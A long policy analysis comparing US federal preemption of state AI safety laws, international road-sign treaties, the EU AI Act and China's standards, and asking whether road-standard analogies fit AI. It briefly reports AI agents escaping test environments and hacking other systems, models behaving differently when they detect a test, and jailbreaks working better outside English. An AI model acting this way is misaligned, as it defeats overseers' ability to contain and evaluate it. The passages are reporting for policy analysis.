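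Rules for a chatbot sold to children can be of both kinds. A state rule that requires age checks or parental controls governs the sale, much like a minimum driving age. A rule that the chatbot must never encourage self-harm governs the product's behavior. The company might comply by adding a filter, or it might have to retrain the model, which may belong to another company. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that, under a ban on state regulation of AI development, laws about how companies offer chatbots would survive more easily than laws that require changes in training.

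Courts may not accept a state's own description of its law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how California, barred by federal law from adding rules for slaughterhouses, instead banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses and was preempted. By the same logic, a state that banned the sale of chatbots trained in a certain way would be regulating training.

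The road-or-car test gives clear answers for training and for state agencies, but not for products whose safety depends on both the model and how someone sells it. Congress would have to draw the line for those products in the statute.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside organization to assess it. CAISI, the federal AI testing center, would license those organizations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office puts CAISI's authorized budget at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

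In return, the draft would preempt for three years every state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Laws that apply to everyone, common-law claims and rules on the use of AI would remain in force. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office divides the laws that states could not enforce into two groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which means replacing them with similar national duties. It would simply preempt others, such as a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data.

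Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, thinks that the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its preemption clause would make it harmful overall. He expects courts to judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording, in which case the clause would override laws well beyond frontier safety. These would almost certainly include the Texas act that gives a defense to companies following the NIST profile, and perhaps child-safety laws such as Idaho's on chatbots. He would accept preemption if Congress displaced state rules only on subjects that it regulated itself.

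### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors moved toward that trade on July 23, when they introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers only for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own agencies and enforce laws that do not target developers. The exception for minors has no carve-out for training, so sorting laws by subject avoids much of the difficulty over chatbots.

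The table compares the two texts.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over three years |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
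| Outside review | By a licensed organization, every six months | Yearly audit; the largest developers also need a licensed organization's assessment at least every six months |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI development | New duties on developers in three areas |
| Preemption ends | After three years | Never |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

Both texts would count the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody had yet been hurt, which would close the gap in the state laws. The July bill also specifies that the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

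The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state law has matched. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. No other federal official, including the president, could use another route to restrict a model on those grounds. That would prevent a repeat of June 2026, when the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model.

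The federal bill limits state rules for more developers than it regulates itself. Section 9 protects developers of any AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company has revenue of $600 million a year and has spent $750 million on AI over three years, enough to train one such model. The state laws require it to publish a safety framework. The federal bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, and Section 9 would stop states from requiring one. But a startup with little revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have federal duties that the states do not impose.

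A new under secretary of commerce could also raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the federal rules until Congress acted, and states could not require safety frameworks for them in the meantime.

The July bill also departs from the car model on lawsuits. A licensed organization that assesses a developer's safety would be immune from claims over a catastrophe, except those for willful misconduct. Bullock notes that when developers pay their own auditors, the fear of being sued is one of the few things that discourage auditors from approving them without proper scrutiny. The bill would replace most of that deterrent with the risk of losing a federal license, so much would depend on how closely the Commerce Department supervised the licensed organizations.

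The word "new" in Section 9 is awkward. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Trahan's office's summary of the July bill, says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the sponsors evidently did not mean to spare existing statutes. A state might still argue that a duty identical to a federal one is not new. If courts agreed, the clause would work rather like the identical-standard rule for cars.

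### Trahan's revision and Anthropic's draft

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated bill that replaces the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. According to the release carried by Targeted News Service, the full text would follow, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that it had not appeared. Obernolte, the lead sponsor of H.R. 9925, has long favored preempting state AI laws, and it is unclear whether he will accept the change.

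If the federal duties stay as they were in July, the revision would matter for future state laws but make little difference to those already passed, none of which sets a shorter reporting deadline or requires more frequent audits. Someone would also have to decide what "more protective" means. A state that required reports within 24 hours but counted fewer events as incidents would be stricter than Congress in one respect and laxer in another. The test for cars is easier to apply, because a judge only has to decide whether two standards are identical.

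On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

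### No money for the states

The FRONTIER Act contains no grants to states. The June draft would pay for research, teacher training, college programs and the security of open-source software, but not for state work on AI safety. Its one condition on state money is small. States and local boards that receive federal job-training funds would have to consider AI forecasts when they update their lists of in-demand occupations.

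The bills instead invite states to enforce federal law. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the developers' incident reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Because each state could decline, the arrangement would not violate the rule against commandeering. Trahan's office argues that several enforcers would keep the federal government from becoming a single point of failure. However, a state would need its own lawyers and engineers, and the July bill has no provision on whether it could keep the penalties it won. States without that staff would probably leave enforcement to the federal government.

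### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of a single rule usually begin with cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. The association counted 131 enacted in 2025, almost none of them about frontier safety, so its estimate is of little use for judging the cost of the laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace.

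Bullock's argument about federal capacity is stronger. Illinois requires audits but gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and he doubts that any state could supervise such a technical program for companies based elsewhere. The Commerce Department could license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California has no realistic way to demand more than a minimal framework. For example, xAI complies with the state's SB 53 by publishing one that, in Bullock's view, describes its precautions only in cursory terms.

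The best reply is that Congress can build federal capacity without displacing the states, because a floor would create the same agency with the same powers. Capacity also depends on who runs the department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns, and CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Under a ceiling, if the department did its job badly, nobody else would have the authority to do it.

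A federal floor does not resolve the complaint about representation. If California sets a stricter rule for a model that people use in every state, Ohio's voters must live with a rule made by people they did not elect. Defenders of state law can answer that California's voters have the same complaint when Congress prevents them from protecting themselves, but this shows only that either choice lets some voters down.

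### The argument for state authority

States have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has not. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. If Congress sets a ceiling in 2027 and then returns to its usual pace, the country could spend years under rules designed for 2026 models. Bullock considers losing future state laws more serious than losing existing ones, because he expects the risks to grow and state legislatures to respond.

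The history of the airbag supports this worry. Federal officials first proposed automatic crash protection in 1969. Later administrations delayed the requirement, revived it and, in 1981, repealed it. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal in 1983, and Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule in 1984, but Congress did not require airbags in all new cars until 1991. No state could require them in the meantime, because a federal standard for protecting people in a crash was already in force.

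Supporters of a ceiling can reply that it could be temporary. Trahan's office defended the three-year limit in the June draft by saying it would force Congress to revisit the subject. An expiry date deals with the airbag problem fairly well if the ceiling covers few subjects, though three years is a long time in AI. The July bill dropped the limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the bill's preemption of state safeguards and its lack of whistleblower provisions.

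Car emissions law contains a compromise that none of these bills has adopted. Since 1967 Congress has let California seek permission to set stricter emission standards than the federal ones, and since 1977 it has let other states copy California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. The arrangement is vulnerable to politics, and Congress canceled three of California's permissions in 2025. For AI, a federal rule plus one stricter alternative would let a state respond to new risks without allowing 50 sets of rules.

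### After the 2026 elections

Democrats will hold a majority in the House from January 2027. If H.R. 9925 has not passed by then, it will expire with the old Congress and have to start again in committees with Democratic chairs. A Democratic House commission on AI had already complained that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Trahan announced her proposed floor 16 days after the election. A House bill with a permanent ceiling now looks unlikely.

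After passing the House, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. In March his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is close to the opposite of a floor that lets states set stricter rules. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) also described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

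Democrats could offer a narrow, temporary ceiling in exchange for audits and emergency powers, and the administration might accept because it would at least gain some preemption. But those who prefer state authority have less reason to bargain than they did in June. If Congress passes nothing, the three state laws will stand and other legislatures can still add their own.

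## Agreement between countries, where no government holds the purse

Congress can regulate AI developers directly or pay states to adopt a rule. Nobody has either power over the world's governments, so countries that want the same safety rules have to persuade one another or use whatever leverage they have. Countries have been trying to standardize road signs this way since before the Second World War. The current treaty has 75 member countries, and most of them use the American stop sign even though the United States is not a member.

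### Three treaties

European governments agreed on a full system of road signs in Geneva on March 30, 1931. The League of Nations' *Convention Concerning the Unification of Road Signals* (1931) required each country to remove signs that used an international design to mean something else as soon as the treaty took effect there. Each country had five years to replace its other nonconforming signs. The treaty fixed shapes more firmly than colors. The League's secretariat said the usual warning signs could combine almost any light color with any dark one.

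The treaty took effect in July 1934. The official record, the United Nations' *Convention sur l'unification de la signalisation routière* (1931), lists 16 countries that ratified or joined the treaty, including France, Italy and the Soviet Union. Germany and Belgium signed but never ratified it, and Britain is not listed.

In September 1949, governments meeting in Geneva wrote a replacement for the 1931 treaty. The United Nations' *Protocol on Road Signs and Signals* (1949) took effect in December 1953 and has 40 parties. Countries switched to it one at a time. Hungary, for example, joined the protocol in July 1962 and gave notice the same day that it was leaving the 1931 treaty. When that notice took effect a year later, the older treaty had fewer than five members left and lapsed.

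The third agreement came out of a conference in Vienna that ended on November 8, 1968. It needed 15 ratifications, which it did not get until June 1977, and it came into force a year later, in June 1978.

| | 1931 convention | 1949 protocol | 1968 convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect | July 1934 | December 1953 | June 1978 |
| Parties | 16 | 40 | 75 |
| Time to replace nonconforming signs | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |

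The time limit grew with each treaty, presumably because countries had more signs to replace. Under the 1968 treaty, each country has its own 15-year period. Andorra joined in September 2024, so it has until September 2040 to finish adopting the 1968 designs. Signs that use a treaty design to mean something else are more dangerous, and countries must deal with them within four years.

New members are still joining. According to the United Nations, 38 of the 75 parties joined after 1992, 27 of them since 2000, although some are successors to countries that broke up. Twelve of the 35 original signatories, including Britain, Spain and Mexico, never ratified.

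These agreements carry no penalties. The 1931 treaty offered governments in a dispute only an advisory opinion from a League committee. The 1968 treaty lets a government take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but more than a dozen parties have opted out of that clause. Countries may also enter reservations on particular designs. Nine European countries did so over one paragraph on how to warn drivers that a stop sign is coming.

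### The American system and the octagon

By 1949 the world had two main systems of road signs. European countries used triangles and circles with symbols that drivers could understand without knowing the local language. American signs used diamonds for warnings and relied mostly on words. The United Nations set up a group of experts to combine the two. In 1951 the group placed signs from six countries beside roads in several American states and tested how far away people could read them.

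The United States helped with these trials but in 1953 declined to join the protocol. American officials said that the states controlled most of the roads, and that an international code might delay the new kinds of sign needed for the high-speed expressways engineers were designing. The country also had little to gain, because it already had a national manual and few drivers would take their cars across the Atlantic.

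The American stop sign spread anyway. The experts had come to favor it by September 1951, when it was still yellow. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968) let each country choose either the red octagon or a red circle containing a triangle, as long as it used the same one throughout its territory. Countries could also choose between triangles and American-style diamonds for warning signs. Most picked the octagon, and amendments proposed in May 2025 would drop the circle. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* records that Lithuania accepted the amendments a year later, with a reservation that lets it keep its flashing green traffic lights.

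Stop signs vary less in shape than in wording from country to country. They are usually octagonal, though Japan uses a triangle. Drivers see "STOP" in most of Europe, "PARE" in much of South America, "ALTO" in Mexico and "DUR" in Turkey.

Some designs also went from Europe to the United States. The committee behind the MUTCD borrowed the European triangle for the yield sign in 1954. It added many symbol signs in 1971, which Hawkins attributes to a wish for international uniformity. The European no-entry disc succeeded after the committee put it on a square and added the words "DO NOT ENTER". A symbol for a disappearing lane did badly. Drivers thought it looked like a milk bottle, and safety experts called it the "rain ahead" sign. The 1978 edition no longer urged states to replace words with symbols quickly.

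### What took the place of money

Cross-border traffic gave countries much of the incentive to adopt uniform road signs that federal grants gave American states. A country with many foreign drivers gains from matching its neighbors, much like West and East with their two sign designs. Britain kept its own signs for decades and changed over in the 1960s, when more tourists were driving to and from the Continent. Drivers in the Americas mostly crossed into countries that already used American designs, and a manual for the whole hemisphere, approved in 1967, drew heavily on the MUTCD. Neighbors don't always match, however. Ireland uses diamonds for warnings, although its only land border is with the United Kingdom, which uses triangles.

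The treaties gave governments a design to match and a target date, which is roughly what a voluntary manual does. Sign makers probably mattered less, since they print the designs governments choose.

Manufacturers had much more influence over vehicle standards. In 1958 European governments agreed, again in Geneva, to recognize one another's approvals of vehicles and parts. A headlamp that passes the agreed test in one member country can be sold in the others without a second test. This saves manufacturers money, so they have a reason to want their governments to join. The United States did not join, because American law has manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Carmakers still build different versions for the two systems.

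AI models are more like headlamps than stop signs, because the main reason for uniform rules is that companies want to sell the same model everywhere, rather than that foreign visitors might misread local law. A government's strongest influence over foreign developers therefore comes from controlling access to its own customers.

### Europe's standards are late

The European Union is the clearest case of a government using that lever on AI. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices. The act states these duties in general terms, such as that a system must be accurate and robust and that people must be able to oversee it. *Harmonized standards* are meant to supply the detail.

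Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests from European standards bodies and then lists in the EU's official journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that meets the law in another way has to prove that its way works. For some systems that identify people by face or voice, a company can assess itself only if it applies the standards in full. Otherwise, it must hire an outside assessor.

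This is less rigid than the regulation that makes the MUTCD binding, since it leaves room for a better method. It also works only if the standards exist. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 30, 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment six months after that deadline. The standards bodies then shortened their procedures and aimed to finish the main documents by the end of 2026, about a year and a half late.

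The law was supposed to bind most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because companies had no standards to follow. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed in May 2026 to move the date to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Europe's standards drafters are not especially slow compared with American highway officials, who took 12 years to get from a first common plan for road signs to a single manual. But the highway officials were writing down existing practices, while Europe's drafters have to decide what terms such as "robust" mean for software that changes every few months.

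### The code of practice and the Commission's new powers

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules under the act, which their developers have had to follow since August 2025. No harmonized standard covers these models yet, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025. Until standards are ready, developers can sign the code and use it to show that they comply, though it does not give them the full presumption of compliance that a harmonized standard would.

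The code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models. The act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Signatories must write a safety framework, assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control over the model, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm.

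| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer whose model weights were stolen might not have to report the theft to any of the three American states, but it would have to tell the Commission's AI Office within five days. If a model caused a death, New York and Illinois would require a report within 72 hours, while the code allows ten days.

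Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among about two dozen early signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the act, and can expect more questions about how it complies.

For the first year, the Commission could do little to a developer that broke the rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

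Reuters (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report of December 4, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, an early test of those powers. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) noted that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the act. If they are right, the Commission can control the sale of a model but not the earlier experiments, during which these incidents happened. No developer appears to have paid a fine under the new powers so far.

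### Standards with no market behind them

The two main international standards organizations published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets out how an organization should manage AI, including who is responsible, how the organization assesses risks and effects on people, and how it checks and improves its own work. Unlike the NIST framework, it allows certification by an outside auditor, so customers can ask for a certificate. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Anthropic have one for at least some of their services.

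An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not its models. Two certified companies can set quite different limits on what their models may do, as they can under the NIST framework. The standard didn't satisfy the EU because it looks at risk largely from the organization's point of view, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. The European standards bodies are therefore writing their own quality management standard. Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one route to a legal defense.

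Government testing bodies have tried to reach more technical agreements. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. China is not a member.

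The network's joint tests show that its members do not yet have a common way of measuring AI safety. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on one Meta model, Llama 3.1. Small differences in their methods and in how each set up the model affected the scores. A later exercise tested two models in ten languages, including French and Telugu. Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. The testers also found that another AI model could not reliably grade the answers without human checks. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents.

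These results are useful and mostly concern how to measure. Members do not have to adopt a shared test or act on a bad score, so each government still decides what score should stop a release.

### China's own standards

China has gone further than most countries in setting numerical standards. Companies generally must assess the security of a generative AI service and register it with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. A national standard for this assessment, in effect since November 2025, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. A separate, compulsory standard specifies how services must label AI-generated content.

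The Chinese test has a precise pass mark, which Western manuals lack, but much of it concerns political content. Its first category of unacceptable answers covers material that violates "core socialist values", so European and Chinese regulators could hardly accept each other's results as proof of safety. The two sides have more in common on process. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, and its standards committee has published a voluntary framework that discusses loss of human control over AI, a risk the European code also covers.

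China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A shared vocabulary would save some work for a company that sells in both markets, even if their pass marks always differ.

### Is there an international paymaster?

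No international body appears to pay countries to adopt AI safety rules or to withhold money from those that don't, though several arrangements come close.

- **Capacity-building funds.** UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund of about $3 billion to give poorer countries skills, data and affordable computing. It is a proposal, and its purpose is access to AI rather than common safety rules.
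- **Development lending.** Development banks lend for digital projects and sometimes expect laws on matters such as data protection. There is no known loan with an AI safety standard among its terms.
- **Shared computing.** European governments jointly fund supercomputers that companies and researchers can use to develop AI. Users must accept conditions, but the computers do not serve as a reward for governments that change their laws.
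- **EU membership.** Countries that want to join the EU must take on its laws, which now include the AI Act. Until then a €6 billion facility pays governments in the Western Balkans as they complete agreed reforms. This is the closest thing to a highway grant, although no payment seems to hang on AI rules, and it reaches only a handful of countries.

Chips offer a stronger lever than any of these, because most advanced AI chips depend on American technology and the US government can refuse to license their export. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that capped chip sales to most countries. A government could get a higher cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and companies could get more chips by meeting security standards for their data centers. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In November 2025 it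 allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

Both cases show that a government can attach terms to hardware. But the terms were meant to keep chips and technology away from rivals, chiefly China. A buyer could meet all of them without ever testing a model for dangerous capabilities. A future administration could add such tests, though a country that was denied American chips might turn to Chinese ones.

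### Does the largest market write everyone's rules?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the best-known version of this claim the "Brussels effect" in 2012. When the EU sets a strict rule, following it everywhere may be cheaper for companies than making a separate European product. Other governments then lose little by copying the rule, because their exporters already obey it.

The argument depends on how much it costs to split the product. Suppose a developer makes €500 million a year in profit from European customers, and the EU introduces one rule that requires tests before the company releases a model and another that bans a popular feature. The table gives the yearly cost of each response.

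| | Follow the rule everywhere | Follow it only in Europe | Leave Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | €100 million | €400 million, with a separate model for Europe | €500 million |
| Remove a popular feature | €350 million, mostly lost sales elsewhere | €70 million | €500 million |

The company would test its model for the whole world and remove the feature only in Europe. If the tests cost €600 million, it would leave the European market. So the Brussels effect should be strongest for rules about training and testing, and weak for rules about how a company offers its product. This resembles the division between car rules and road rules within the United States.

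The evidence in AI fits this only partly. Most leading Western developers signed a European code whose safety duties apply to the model itself, so their work under it should benefit users everywhere. But these companies had already published safety frameworks, and the code draws on them, so Europe may mostly have spread practices the companies already had. The American state laws share the code's basic duties but not its threshold or deadlines, which suggests that legislators did not simply copy the code.

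Meta, by contrast, used the license for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, to deny people and companies based in the EU the right to use them directly. It had earlier complained about unpredictable European regulation. Customers elsewhere could use the models immediately. A developer that gives its models away loses little by leaving a market, so conditions on market access have little influence over it.

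Other governments have borrowed selectively from the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk list, but its largest fines are about $20,000 and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. Japan's 2025 law has no fines. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, partly because standards were lacking and partly under pressure from companies and the Trump administration. Other countries presumably feel little need to copy duties that the EU has yet to apply.

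The claim therefore holds for a few testing and documentation duties on companies that want to sell in Europe, but is unproven for the rest. The Commission's first investigations will provide better evidence. If the Commission restricts a model and the developer changes it for all customers, a European decision will have set a standard outside Europe without a treaty or a grant.

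## Does the comparison with roads hold for AI?

American road signs became uniform through a manual, a model code and conditions on grants, and governments could use all three for AI safety standards. The argument that they would get the same result has six premises:

1. Agreement is valuable in itself, so matching a neighbor's rule is worth something even if the rule isn't the best one.
2. People know enough about what the standard should contain to write it down.
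3. The technology changes more slowly than jurisdictions adopt the standard.
4. The jurisdictions control the thing being standardized.
5. Compliance is easy to see.
6. The government that provides the money wants the standard adopted.

Roads didn't meet all of these conditions perfectly. For instance, nobody can see in daylight that a sign will be too dim at night. But roads came close enough for slow, mostly voluntary cooperation to work.

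### 1. Agreement is valuable in itself

Mismatched road signs can kill people, because a driver who has learned that an octagon means stop may react too late to a circle that means the same thing. Differences between AI laws don't hurt anyone in this way and mainly affect the developers' lawyers. For example, someone in Ohio who asks a chatbot for medical advice is no worse off because New York and California have different deadlines for incident reports.

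Agreement still has some value for report forms and test methods, because each state gains from matching the others, but it has none for the acceptable level of risk, because a state may gain investment by being laxer than its neighbor.

Uniformity is also much riskier for AI than for roads. If every state relied on the same safety test, a dangerous model that the test missed would pass in all of them. American highway officials also approved a bad design nationwide, the symbol for a lane that ends, but they could discover the problem by asking drivers what the symbol meant.

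### 2. The content is well enough known to fix

American cities had been using stop signs for 20 years when the joint committee finished the first national sign manual in 1935. Few disputes remained, and the committee could settle most of them by testing what drivers could see.

AI safety testing is much less mature. The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, concluded that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", according to the news account *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. One reason is that some models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's press release on the report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

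A stop sign reflects the same amount of light whether or not an inspector is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a nerve agent in 500 different ways and it refuses every time. If the model detected that the questions were a test, perhaps from their format, the testers cannot conclude that it would also refuse a terrorist.

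Governments that disagree about how to regulate AI largely agree that current evaluations fall short. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that models can get inflated scores and that test conditions can differ from the real world.

Auditing standards are also unsettled. Illinois will require audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but AI safety auditors so far have mostly proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. It also discusses the risks of companies paying their own auditors, a problem Bullock expects in Illinois.

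Even a capable auditor with good access may struggle to interpret what it finds. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret it.

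Legislators know how to require a process, as three states have done, but they don't yet know what makes a good test or what score should stop a release.

One response is to let states try different rules before anyone fixes a national one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, and they warn that early design choices can shape a technology's governance for a long time. With road signs, cities and states tried their own designs first, and the board that numbered the interstate routes in 1925 began by tabulating the signs already in use. Illinois could provide a similar trial for AI audits. If its auditors find dangers that the companies missed, California and New York can make their own audits compulsory, and if the auditors approve everything, other states will have avoided copying a mistake.

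The reply is that AI is poorly suited to state experiments. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so an audit done for Illinois also covers the model used in Ohio, and no unaffected group of states is left for comparison. The worst outcomes are also too rare to learn from. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, or about one catastrophe every ten years between them. A rule that halved the risk would make it one every 20 years, and legislators would have to wait several decades to be confident that the rule had worked. A state that experimented with having no rule would also expose its neighbors to the risk.

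This reply is convincing about how much risk to allow but less so about methods. Other states can read an Illinois audit and see whether the auditor found something the company had left out, even without a comparison group. They would learn more if every state recorded incidents and audit findings the same way, so harmonizing the records first would make experiments with the rules more useful.

### 3. The technology changes more slowly than jurisdictions adopt

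METR estimates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. For each AI model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that it can run unattended for two hours.

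Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. States get two years to adopt a new edition of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). If the trend held for two years, time horizons would double about 6.7 times, growing roughly 100-fold. A state could then begin adopting a standard when models could do tasks that take about three working days and finish when they could do tasks that take about 16 months of work.

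The trend may not hold, so the next table shows the same calculation for slower rates. The third column uses four years, the time all 50 states took to adopt a drinking age of 21.

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over two years | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 100 times | about 10,000 times |
| 4 months | 64 times | about 4,100 times |
| 7 months | about 11 times | about 116 times |
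| 12 months | 4 times | 16 times |

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025. Even if the doubling time rose to twelve months, which would be a sharp slowdown, task length would quadruple during one two-year adoption period.

Researchers have questioned the measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons were much less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30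 minutes to five hours. This matters less for current models, which are well past 30 minutes, because beyond that point difficulty rises steadily each time the human time doubles.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that benchmarks overstate the length of the tasks that models handle in real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the actual figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The length of tasks handled at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. METR warns that its own tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

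Naam's figures are probably the better guide to how fast AI will change office work, but the benchmarks may be more accurate for dangerous misuse, which safety rules have to address. A hacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and can run the model again if it hasn't, which is closer to the conditions of a benchmark than to those of an ordinary job.

Tests are already going out of date faster than states could adopt them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presented an enlarged set of tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. By March the new set was nearly too easy. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that one model's estimated task length was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A legislature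 that had written those tasks into law in February would have had an outdated test within about three months.

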